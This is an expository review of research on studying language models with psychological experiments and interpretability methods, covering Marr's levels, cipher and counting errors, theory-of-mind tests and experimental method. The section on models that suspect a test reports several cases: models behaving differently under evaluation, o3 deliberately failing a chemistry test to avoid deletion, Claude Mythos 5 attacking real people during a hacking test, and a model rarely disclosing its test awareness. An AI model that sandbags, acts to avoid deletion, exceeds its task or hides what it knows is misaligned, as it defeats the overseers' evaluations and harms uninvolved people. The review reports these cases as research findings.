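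A researcher can test whether the wording of a question matters by giving each version to an identical copy of a language model. A psychologist can give the two versions to different people, who will differ in other ways too, or to the same person twice, who may remember the first version. Resetting the model between trials removes all trace of earlier ones, which prevents the practice effects that may have changed the results of Grandy and colleagues' memory experiment.

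Anyone who has a model's weights can also change the activity of one unit, leave everything else unchanged, and run the same sentence again. Ku and colleagues compare this to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control genetically targeted nerve cells, but a living brain never returns to exactly the same state for a second run. Finally, engineers write down the objective they train a network to achieve, whereas psychologists have to infer what problems shaped the human mind.

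Other features make language models harder to study than people. Few volunteers in experiments have read the journals, but a language model's training data may include the test and published discussions of it, a problem researchers call contamination. Writing new test items only partly solves this. Musawi and Lu (2025) point out in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* that outsiders can hardly ever tell whether a company has since trained its model on the new items.

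Results can also go out of date quickly or apply to only one version of a product. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was much better at reversing a list of words in its chat window than through the interface that programmers use. A thousand runs of one model are also more like a thousand trials with one person than one trial with each of a thousand people, so researchers can learn a great deal from them about that model but very little about the next one.

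### The disagreement over Marr's levels

Ku and colleagues sort their methods by Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the steps and representations it uses, and the parts that carry them out. Other researchers have applied the levels differently, partly because both the training process and the trained network can be analysed.

In 2020 Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed recommended Marr's levels to machine-learning researchers, whose debates often made no progress because the participants started from different assumptions. They used the levels to analyse learning, so they focused on the algorithm that adjusts a network. In 2024 Adam Davies and Ashkan Khakzar analysed the trained network instead, separating the question of which representations it has learned from the question of what operations it performs on them. If a model counts the letters in a list, Hamrick and Mohamed's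 kind of analysis explains how it acquired its weights, while Davies and Khakzar's explains how those weights produce the number.

The choice also affects what problem the model is taken to be solving. Angelou's blog post *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* lists several goals that people attribute to language models, including modelling how word meanings are related, producing text that follows instructions or suits the user, and performing whatever task the user has requested. Suppose a model is asked to count the letters in a list of 29 and answers "30". The answer is wrong if the model's goal is to count, but if its goal is to predict text, "30" may be a reasonable guess for a system that has lost track, because the number 30 is much more common in writing than 29.

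Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that fails to hide the details beneath it. Researchers have to argue for where they draw the boundaries between levels. For example, Ku and colleagues treat a language model's units and weights as its physical parts, but the same weights can run on different chips, so someone else could treat the chips as the physical parts and the weights as part of the algorithm. Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur this boundary.

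Philosophers also disagree about which level matters most. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that only the algorithm shows what kind of system a language model is, and that the training objective reveals almost nothing about this. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) consider the methods for finding belief-like states inside a model too fragile, and want researchers to start from behaviour instead.

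Some of these disputes may arise because people use Marr's three levels to draw too many distinctions. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* sorts explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, the period they cover and how widely they apply. The period covered separates an account of training from an account of the trained network. Marr could ignore this distinction in his main example, a cash register, because it does not learn.

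### Predicting mistakes from the training objective

McCoy and colleagues' study is the best-known attempt to explain language models by starting from what engineers trained them to do, which is to predict each word from the words before it (autoregression). Biologists often reason this way. Clark's nutcrackers, which hide thousands of seeds and return for them months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on hidden food. A body adapted to one purpose can also cause trouble when it serves another. Some biologists trace people's back pain to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. McCoy and colleagues expected language models to have similar trouble with tasks unlike predicting text.

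One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Since the rule fixes the answer, it should make no difference how common the decoded words are. But a model that has learned the rule imperfectly will find more than one answer possible, and Bayes' rule then describes how to choose among them:

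P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The term on the left is the probability of an answer given the coded text, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right measures how well the coded text fits the answer. The second is how probable the answer is as a piece of writing, ignoring the coded text.

One of McCoy and colleagues' test sentences decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" The numbers below are invented. They describe a model that is fairly good at decoding the cipher and has only the last word left.

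| Answer | Fit with "bjy" | Probability in the sentence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| own | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The wrong answer, "own", has the higher probability, at 0.005 / 0.0059, or about 85 per cent. If the model were better at the cipher, so that the fit for "own" fell to 0.0001, the product for "own" would fall to 0.00005 and "owl" would have a probability of about 95 per cent. If the model were very poor at the cipher, both words would fit about equally well, and the more common one would almost always have the higher probability.

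This calculation describes the problem that training poses, at Marr's computational level. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a language model performs it. Their analysis led them to predict that models would do better when the right answer is probable text. They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, because models have seen more examples of the common ones, and that the probability of the input would matter less than that of the answer, but would still matter.

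### What GPT-4 got wrong in 2023

McCoy and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. The scores are outdated because far more capable models have since replaced both, but the pattern of mistakes is still the main evidence for the approach.

For the cipher, McCoy and colleagues started with 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and an even less probable set by shuffling the words. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the news sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones, although the same rule applies to both. For the sentence about the bridge, it wrote "own". When they put one unlikely word in a sentence like this, both models gave the likely word more often than the correct one.

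GPT-4's mistakes were further from the correct answer with a rarer cipher, a shift of 10. It decoded one sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be, that is the question". The formula predicts such mistakes from a model that has barely learned the rule, because a famous quotation is highly probable whatever the input.

Counting gave a similar result. According to Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when a list contained 30 letters but only 17 per cent of the time when it contained 29. Length cannot explain the difference, because a longer list should be slightly harder to count, but 30 appears more often in text than 29. Across lists of up to 100 letters or words, GPT-4's accuracy was more closely related to how common the correct number is in text than to how large it is.

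People also favour round numbers, although they are not trained to predict internet text. Someone who glances at a jar of 29 sweets is more likely to guess 30 than 29. The counting result alone therefore suggests only that GPT-4 was estimating and favoured common answers. It does not show how GPT-4 made the estimate, which is Kelly's complaint about explanations of this kind.

Other results are harder to explain by an ordinary human habit. GPT-4 could sometimes multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it never managed to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It sorted words correctly into alphabetical order 80 per cent of the time, and into reverse order 32 per cent. Although reverse alphabetical order might just be harder, since people also learn the alphabet forwards, McCoy and colleagues found that web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often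 as its reverse. Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers equally well in both directions.

A shift of 13 provided a test of the prediction that the probability of the output matters more than that of the input. Because 13 is half the alphabet, encoding and decoding are the same operation, but encoding turns ordinary English into improbable strings of letters and decoding does the reverse. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the news sentences but encoded only 21 per cent of them, so the probability of the output evidently did matter more.

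McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the harder ones are impossible for them. They asked the models for direct answers, although they knew that asking a model to work step by step often helps.

### Retests on reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company had trained it to work through a problem in writing before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. If the mistakes came from predicting text, this extra training might remove them.

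McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 often did nearly as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 per cent of the time and from the first letters every time. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

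Perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse alphabetical order. They also counted the tokens o1 used to work out each answer, much as Sternberg had used response times. The model used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, though it got almost all of both right.

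McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could affect a reasoning model in two ways. The model writes its intermediate steps by predicting text, so the steps may drift towards what is common. It may also follow a line of reasoning because the answer it leads to looks plausible. The researchers could not check either idea because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users.

Later cipher tests support the same conclusion. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that models often decoded part of a message and guessed the rest from its meaning, sometimes writing a synonym of the right word. When the researchers added noise to the most predictable messages, the score of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 24 to 6 per cent.

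Musawi and Lu tested GPT-4o, a model without o1's reasoning training, on ciphers with shifts of 3, 6 and 9. With no restriction on how it answered, the model got 82 per cent of ordinary English texts right with a shift of 3, the most common of these ciphers, and 40 and 34 per cent with shifts of 6 and 9. On nonsense words it scored 16, 20 and 18 per cent, so the common cipher gave no advantage. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how some English words look in the common cipher. That would explain these scores better than a general skill at common tasks would. However, when they asked for the answer alone, GPT-4o did better on nonsense words with the common shift, scoring 10 per cent against 0 and 2 with the others.

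Language models have become much better at counting. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models, each of which answered five letter-counting questions 100 times. They were right 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent of the time with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, September 2026) found that models still struggled to count when they answered directly, and that they gave too much weight to the most recent letters. Models that reasoned went back over the letters, checked their running totals, and used more tokens when there were more letters.

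The remaining errors may have a different cause. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that reasoning models failed on long counting tasks, and attributes this partly to small slips that add up. A model with a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step will complete 100 steps without one only about 37 per cent of the time. Such errors make counting to 30 slightly harder than counting to 29, whereas GPT-4 scored better on 30. But these three studies did not compare common numbers with rare ones of similar size, so it is unclear whether current models still favour the common ones when they make a mistake.

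### What the approach predicts when training has several objectives

In 2023 McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word prediction, because it took up most of a model's training. After testing o1, they concluded that a complete analysis must include every kind of training a model has received. One can work out roughly what the approach should predict when all of them are included.

One common form of reinforcement learning rewards good answers but penalises a model for moving away from its earlier predictions. In the ideal case, training leads to

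new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward multiplies the probability of a right answer by 50 relative to a wrong one. In the earlier example "owl" had a probability of 15 per cent and "own" 85. The new odds are 15 × 50 = 750 to 85, which gives "owl" about 90 per cent. A right answer that began at 1 per cent would have odds of 50 to 99, or about a third. Training has raised the accuracy in both cases, but the less probable answer is still at a disadvantage. The scores for o1 look like this, although OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show whether the formula applies.

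With a factor of 10,000 instead of 50, the answer that began at 1 per cent would reach 99 per cent. So sensitivity to probability should fade first on tasks where a computer can check the answer and training can reward it heavily, such as counting, mathematics and programming. It should last longer on tasks that developers rarely reward. If the reward comes from people's ratings, training should also favour answers that people like, whether or not they are right.

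Adding objectives also makes the approach harder to test. McCoy and colleagues took o1's improvement as a sign of its training in reasoning and its remaining mistakes as a sign of next-word prediction. Both readings are plausible, but almost any mixture of success and failure would have fitted them. For a stricter test, researchers would have to predict the size of the effect in advance, which requires knowing how much of each kind of training a model has had. Companies seldom disclose this, so knowing the objectives is less of an advantage than it was in 2023.

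Researchers can avoid the problem by training their own small networks. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained networks to determine whether a string of 50 ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. When the training data included few long worked solutions, networks trained only to predict the next token failed on new strings, and those also trained with reinforcement learning did clearly better. Researchers could use the same design with some answers made more common than others in the training data, and measure how much reinforcement learning it takes before a network stops favouring the common ones.

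## Behavioural experiments on language models, 2022–2026

McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to predict which tasks would be hard for a language model. Researchers in machine psychology, which studies AI systems through the kinds of behavioural experiments used on people, more often start from an experiment that psychologists have already run. They turn it into text or pictures, give it to a model and compare the model's answers with people's.

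### GPT-3 and the classic experiments

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, who later helped to build Centaur, published one of the first such studies in 2023. They tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, with well-known experiments on judgement and decision-making. One was Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem. People read about Linda, who cared deeply about social justice as a student, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Like most people, GPT-3 chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

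Tversky and Kahneman thought that people go wrong because they judge how well Linda fits the description. GPT-3 may have done something similar, but many textbooks discuss the problem and report what most people answer, so it could also have been repeating text from its training data. Overall, it did as well as people or better on short stories of this kind. Small changes to the stories made its answers much worse, which suggests that it depended partly on their familiar wording.

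Binz and Schulz also used tasks with freshly generated numbers, which a model cannot have memorised. In one, the player chooses between two slot machines after seeing a few payouts. If the first machine has paid 50, 52 and 54 and the second has paid 49 once, a player with one choice left should take the first. A player with six choices left has a reason to try the second, because if it turns out to be better, they can use it five more times. People explore more when they have more choices left. GPT-3 outscored people on this task but showed no tendency to seek out the machine it had less information about, a difference that the score alone would not reveal.

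*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 35 language models, using ten measures of behaviour from seven experiments. Many of the models were fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so their results were not independent, and the team's statistical analysis accounted for this.

Some experiments compare a model with the laws of probability as well as with people. For any two events, the probabilities must satisfy

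P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Ku and colleagues report that probability judgements by GPT-4 and Meta's Llama models systematically break the rules of probability, as people's do. For example, someone who gives rain a 40 per cent chance, wind 50 per cent and both together 30 per cent should give at least one of them 60 per cent, but might say 70. When researchers ask about the same event repeatedly, the answers of both people and GPT-4 also vary most for events of intermediate probability.

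Psychologists explain this second pattern in people by proposing that they imagine a few cases and count. With ten imagined cases, the typical spread of answers is about 16 points for an event with a probability of 50 per cent and 9 points for one of 10 per cent. GPT-4 might do something equivalent, but the shared pattern is weak evidence for this, because answers near 0 or 100 have less room to vary however a system arrives at them.

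### Colours, musical notes and names

Psychologists have long asked people to rate how similar pairs of colours are, and used the ratings to work out how people represent colour. Roger Shepard developed a method for this called multidimensional scaling. A computer plots each colour as a point and moves the points until the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible.

People judge red and violet to be fairly similar, although their wavelengths are further apart than those of any other pair among red, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet. When these six colours are arranged so that similar ones are close together, they therefore form a circle, the familiar colour wheel, rather than the line that wavelength alone would produce. If the circle is evenly spaced with neighbours 1 unit apart, colours two steps apart are 1.73 units from each other and opposite colours are 2.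 Musical notes form a helix because they sound less alike as the gap between them widens but become more alike again at an octave.

Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked language models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from six perceptual domains. According to Ku and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings produced the colour wheel, and ratings of musical notes by models including GPT-3 produced the pitch helix. The models had evidently learned a good deal from written language about the relations among colours and among sounds.

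It is less clear in what form the models had learned these arrangements of colours and pitches. Many books describe the colour wheel itself, and musicians give notes an octave apart the same letter. A model could rely on these descriptions without having a general representation of colour or pitch. The ratings also don't show whether a model uses the same arrangement for other tasks, such as suggesting a paint to go with a green sofa. To find out, researchers would have to use the arrangement to predict the model's suggestions, then test those predictions.

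People asked directly about prejudice often say what they think is acceptable, so psychologists use indirect tests, many of which measure response speed. People confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly", and the classic explanation is that memory links singing directly to canaries but links flying to birds in general, which adds a step. The Implicit Association Test, introduced in 1998, applies this idea to social groups. In many studies, people responded faster when the test paired names for minority groups with negative adjectives than with positive ones.

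Developers train chat models to avoid prejudiced statements, so direct questions may reveal equally little about the models' biases. Ku and colleagues describe an adaptation in which a model assigns one of two names, such as Julia and Ben, to each word in a list. GPT-4 often gave "home", "parent" and "wedding" to Julia and "office", "management" and "salary" to Ben. When the researchers asked it directly whether women are poor at management, it answered cautiously and advised against stereotypes.

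Ku and colleagues infer that the model has associations that its later training conceals. The experiment does show that this training changed GPT-4's answers to direct questions more than its choices in the word task, but the answers and the choices don't contradict each other. A person can connect Julia with weddings and sincerely reject the claim that women manage badly, and critics of the human test have similarly argued that knowing a stereotype differs from believing it. The word task also gives a model little to go on except whether a name is male or female. It matters more whether the associations affect what a model does, and Ku and colleagues report that they also appear in its decisions.

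### Searching pictures and reasoning aloud

In 1980 Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade compared two kinds of visual search. People find a red circle among green circles almost instantly, however many green ones there are. When the red circle is among both green circles and red squares, the search takes longer with each item added. Treisman explained this by proposing that people register colours and shapes across the whole scene at once but must attend to one place at a time to combine them. People who see a red square and a blue circle too briefly may report a red circle, an error called an illusory conjunction.

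Vision-language models are language models with an added component for encoding pictures. In 2024, Declan Campbell and colleagues ran versions of these experiments on such models, measuring accuracy instead of response time. According to a summary by Ku and colleagues, the models were highly accurate when the target had a unique colour, but in the mixed search they became less accurate as the number of items grew. They made mistakes resembling illusory conjunctions when they described several objects. They could reliably judge the number of objects only up to a limit, like people who have no time to count.

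The models' mistakes depend on which features the objects share. In the first search, only the target is red, so mixing up colours and shapes cannot produce a second red circle. In the mixed search, a model could produce one by combining the red of the squares with the shape of the green circles. Every distractor in both searches differs from the target in exactly one feature, so resemblance to the target does not easily explain why the mixed search is harder. Campbell and colleagues could predict the models' error rates from how likely the features in a picture were to interfere with one another.

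This is good evidence that the models represented colour and shape separately and sometimes combined them wrongly. A drop in accuracy alone would have been much weaker evidence, because serial and parallel processes can produce the same totals, as Townsend proved for search times. Researchers can also use the result to design hard pictures in advance, by filling them with objects that share features.

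Ku and colleagues describe another experiment that used psychology to predict failures. Models usually do better when they write out their reasoning, but psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. In one such task, people study strings of letters that follow a hidden rule and then judge whether new strings follow it. A simple rule might allow a T, any number of S's and then an X, so TSSX is correct and TXSS is not, though real experiments use more complicated rules. People often learn the pattern without being able to state it, and those who try to work it out may do worse.

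In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues tested language models on this task and two others. In one, the models had to recognise a face among others that fit a similar description. A verbal description leaves out the details that distinguish such faces. In the other, they had to learn labels that mostly follow a rule but have exceptions. Anyone who explains each example is likely to look for a rule and apply it too widely. Reasoning aloud made the models less accurate on all three tasks. In the largest drop, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 36 percentage points below GPT-4o, which answered directly.

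Liu and colleagues chose six tasks on which thinking in words harms people's performance. Reasoning also harmed the models on three of these tasks, and had mixed effects on the other three. The human findings were therefore a useful guide to where models might fail, but each prediction needed testing. Reasoning helps on some tasks that psychologists use to study irrationality. Ku and colleagues report that when models wrote out their reasoning before choosing between gambles, they almost always took the one with the highest average payout. Without reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities at all.

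### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others believe, want and know. Psychologists disagree about which animals have it, and researchers now also debate whether language models do. The debate about language models is a good example of how much conclusions can depend on the details of an experiment.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard test, the false-belief task, in 1983. In a typical version, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother then moves it to a drawer. The experimenter asks where the boy will look for it. The right answer is the cupboard, because the boy did not see the move. A child who ignores the boy's belief will say the drawer, where the chocolate really is. According to Keller and Eisenmann, children acquire the ability this task tests between the ages of four and six. Younger children tend to say the drawer.

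Michal Kosinski gave language models false-belief tasks, which test whether they can tell that a character believes something untrue. To prevent the models from relying on published examples, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and does not look inside. Each task also included three versions of its story in which the character knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four stories. In the reversed versions of the bag story, the popcorn and chocolate change places. A model had to get all eight stories right to pass a task. A system guessing between two answers each time would manage this once in 256 attempts on average. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Two GPT-3.5 models from the preceding months passed 20 per cent.

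James Strachan and colleagues (2024) used a wider set of tests and compared the models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, such as a guest calling the curtains ugly without knowing that the host has just bought them. When asked whether the guest knew, GPT-4 tended to answer that it could not tell from the story. When asked whether the guest was more likely to have known or not, it answered correctly. GPT-4 had apparently made the inference but tended not to commit to it, which in Chomsky's terms is a failure of performance more than of competence.

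Keller and Eisenmann report that critics suspected contamination in Strachan's study, because GPT-4's training data probably included many of the published tests. Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote a new set. GPT-4 did much better than chance on it but scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task. Van Duijn and colleagues (2023) had found that large models such as GPT-4 could pass a well-known test of what one character believes about another's belief, but sometimes failed when the researchers reworded it. Both results suggest that familiar wording raised the earlier scores but does not explain all of the models' success.

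In 2023 Tomer Ullman tested GPT-3.5 on false-belief stories that he had altered so that the character would no longer hold a false belief. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate" but is transparent, so the character can see what is inside. GPT-3.5 got the original story right but answered for the altered one that the character would believe the bag contained chocolate. A four-year-old who passes the original by thinking about what the character can see should also pass the altered version. Ullman argued that a few failures of this kind should count for more than a high average score, since a system can pass many similar stories by using one shortcut that works for all of them.

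This rule is reasonable when the changes are as simple as this one, but it needs a comparison with people. A hurried reader may also miss the word "transparent", and nobody would conclude that the reader lacks a theory of mind. Kosinski's versions in which the character knows the truth also partly answer Ullman, because a model that always predicted a false belief would have failed them.

Pi and colleagues (2025) examined the mistakes. To answer correctly, a model has to infer that people can see into a transparent bag, that the character has therefore seen the popcorn, and that the character believes the bag contains popcorn. Only the last step is about belief. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors disappeared when Pi and colleagues stated such consequences in the story. The models had mostly made errors about bags and eyesight, which they had learned about only from text.

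However, adding the missing steps also makes the question easier. Once a story says that the character can see the popcorn, a model could answer "popcorn" merely because the story has just mentioned it. Pi and colleagues' result therefore weakens Ullman's evidence that the models could not represent beliefs, but it does not show that they could. A stricter test would add an equally prominent sentence about something the character cannot see.

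Another approach is to test whether a model can use someone else's false belief. Wimmer and Perner had observed that deceiving someone requires anticipating what that person will wrongly believe. Thilo Hagendorff (2024) gave models stories in which a burglar asks where a valuable object is, and found that larger models such as GPT-4 could choose a misleading answer. This shows that a model can use a false belief as part of a plan, at least in a short story with few options.

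All these scores are out of date, and even Keller and Eisenmann's review of July 2026 relies mainly on tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The disagreement about how to interpret the tests applies equally to newer models, because a model could still get a perfect score on familiar stories by using a shortcut.

### How to run a sound experiment

Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, treat behavioural experiments as the same inference problem whether the subject is a person or a machine. An investigator starts with several explanations of a behaviour, some more plausible than others, and uses Bayes' rule to update how plausible each one is. They then discuss contamination, prompt wording, randomness and the translation of tasks into text, all of which can make a result fit the wrong explanation.

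An example with invented numbers shows why contamination matters so much. Suppose a model either tracks beliefs or has memorised published tests, and both explanations seem equally likely. On a famous story, the model would answer correctly about 95 per cent of the time in either case, so a correct answer doesn't help distinguish between them. On a new kind of story, a model that tracks beliefs might be right 90 per cent of the time and one that has memorised the tests 30 per cent. One correct answer then raises the probability that the model tracks beliefs from 50 to 75 per cent, and correct answers on three unrelated stories raise it to 96 per cent. Three correct answers to the same story would be much weaker evidence, since a shortcut that happened to work on that story would work each time.

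New items should differ in more than names and places. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends several parallel forms of each item, so that researchers can separate the ability they want to measure from recall of the training data. It also warns that rigid instructions can change what a question measures. For example, asking a model to describe how a highly conscientious person would organise the week mainly tests whether it follows instructions.

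Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites research in which extra spaces, different punctuation or a new order of examples changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In other work, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. If a questionnaire produces such contradictory answers, the total score does not measure a personality trait, even if it falls in the human range. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, therefore advises varying the format, order and language of a task, and testing several models, including versions from before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In one study Lin describes, GPT-4 reproduced known personality differences between Americans and South Koreans when told to play each, but GPT-3.5 did not.

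Because a model usually generates words partly at random, researchers also need to run each prompt many times. If the model gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, an estimate from 20 runs is typically off by about 10 percentage points, and one from 100 runs by about 5. More runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative prompt, so researchers need to vary the wording as well.

People in experiments usually receive an explanation and some practice, while a model may receive only the question. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen revisited research that had found language models less reliable than people at handling deeply nested sentences. The people in that research had been trained in the task. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, they did better than the people had. As with Firestone's comparisons of human and machine vision, part of the apparent difference had come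 from how the researchers ran the test.

Yax and Palminteri use *umwelt*, a biologist's term for the world as an animal senses it, to describe how a language model perceives and interacts with its surroundings. Models receive text as tokens, so a model asked about the letters in a word may never have received them separately. Translating a task into text can also remove the difficulty that made it interesting. A person doing a slot-machine task has to remember earlier payouts, whereas a prompt can list them all. If a model then chooses better than people, it may be because it had less to remember.

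### Models that suspect a test

Volunteers in experiments often try to work out what the experimenter wants. In the early 1960s the psychologist Martin Orne looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. He had participants add up rows of random numbers, tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next, and they carried on for hours. They seem to have assumed that the experiment had some purpose and that a good participant would persevere. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that suggest an experiment's purpose. These cues can ruin an experiment, because participants who guess the hypothesis may act to confirm it or to look good.

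Language models now often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports similar findings for the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

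To judge whether Mythos 5.2 can tell a test from ordinary use, investigators need the rate of false alarms as well as the figure of 96 per cent, as in experiments on hearing faint tones. If the model raised the possibility of a test in nearly every real conversation too, the high figure would not show that it could tell the difference. A model's suspicion also matters to an experiment only if it changes the model's behaviour.

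Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests with how they behaved in similar situations during real use. The models came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles while carrying out long tasks. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect them to be more careful there. The difference was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for.

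Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that a test was under way made no significant difference. Stating its true purpose changed the results substantially in one direction, and stating a false purpose changed them in the other. Orne found something very similar in people. Laboratory subjects all know they are in an experiment, but their beliefs about its purpose distort the results.

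*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a smaller experiment using a programming task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's, although it seems to disagree, because the added sentence mentions behaviour and so also hints at the purpose of the test. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

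The supposed consequences of a test can affect a model's performance. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. An investigator who saw only the submitted answers would have concluded that o3 knew little chemistry.

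A model's written suspicion that it is being tested is not a reliable guide to why it acted. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that everything was a test may therefore have been more an excuse for the attacks than their cause. The researchers recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model has written that the situation is not real.

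Writing new test items does little to prevent test awareness, because a new false-belief story is still recognisable as a false-belief story. Psychologists sometimes disguise an experiment as something else, or ask participants afterwards what they thought it was about. Researchers can do both with a language model, but its answer about the experiment's purpose may be incomplete. O'Brien reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

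Anthropic has looked for signs of test awareness in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether these choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

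## Explaining language models from the inside, 2021–2026

Anthropic could look for test awareness inside its models because researchers had spent several years learning to interpret the internal activity of networks. This research, called mechanistic interpretability, explains a network's behaviour by identifying the representations and operations inside it. Work on language models grew rapidly from 2021, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how some very small models continue a phrase that appeared earlier in a text.

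### The parallel with behaviourism

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare this research to psychology's turn from behaviourism to mental processes. They argue that most research on deep networks still rests on the behaviourist assumption that a model's behaviour is enough to explain what it can and cannot do. They also classify many older explanation methods as behaviourist. If a program rejects a loan application, one such method picks out the parts of the application that mattered most, such as the applicant's income. Another finds a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an extra £3,000 a year. Both methods relate inputs to outputs, much as Watson related stimuli to responses, and leave out the steps in between.

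The comparison is useful but loose. Watson and Skinner left inner states out of psychology on principle, while researchers who study a network's inputs and outputs often want to know why it made a particular decision. Davies and Khakzar themselves note that the two kinds of research on deep networks began at about the same time, and they consider them complementary. Connectionists such as Elman had also been examining hidden units since around 1990.

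Sternberg could only infer a mental search from response times, whereas interpretability researchers can observe and change a network's activity directly. Their work therefore resembles neuroscience more than the cognitive psychology of the 1960s.

### Probing

A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict a property of a token from the list of numbers that represents it in one layer of a language model. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the training examples were (3, 1) and (4, 2) for two nouns and (1, 3) and (2, 5) for two verbs. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first and answers "noun" if the result is positive gets all four right. If it also works on new words, the lists contain information about parts of speech.

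Neuroscientists call the same technique decoding. They might train a program to tell from brain recordings which picture a person is looking at. In an influential study of BERT, a 2018 language model, researchers used the accuracy of probes at different layers to argue that the model registers surface features of a text first, then grammar, then meaning.

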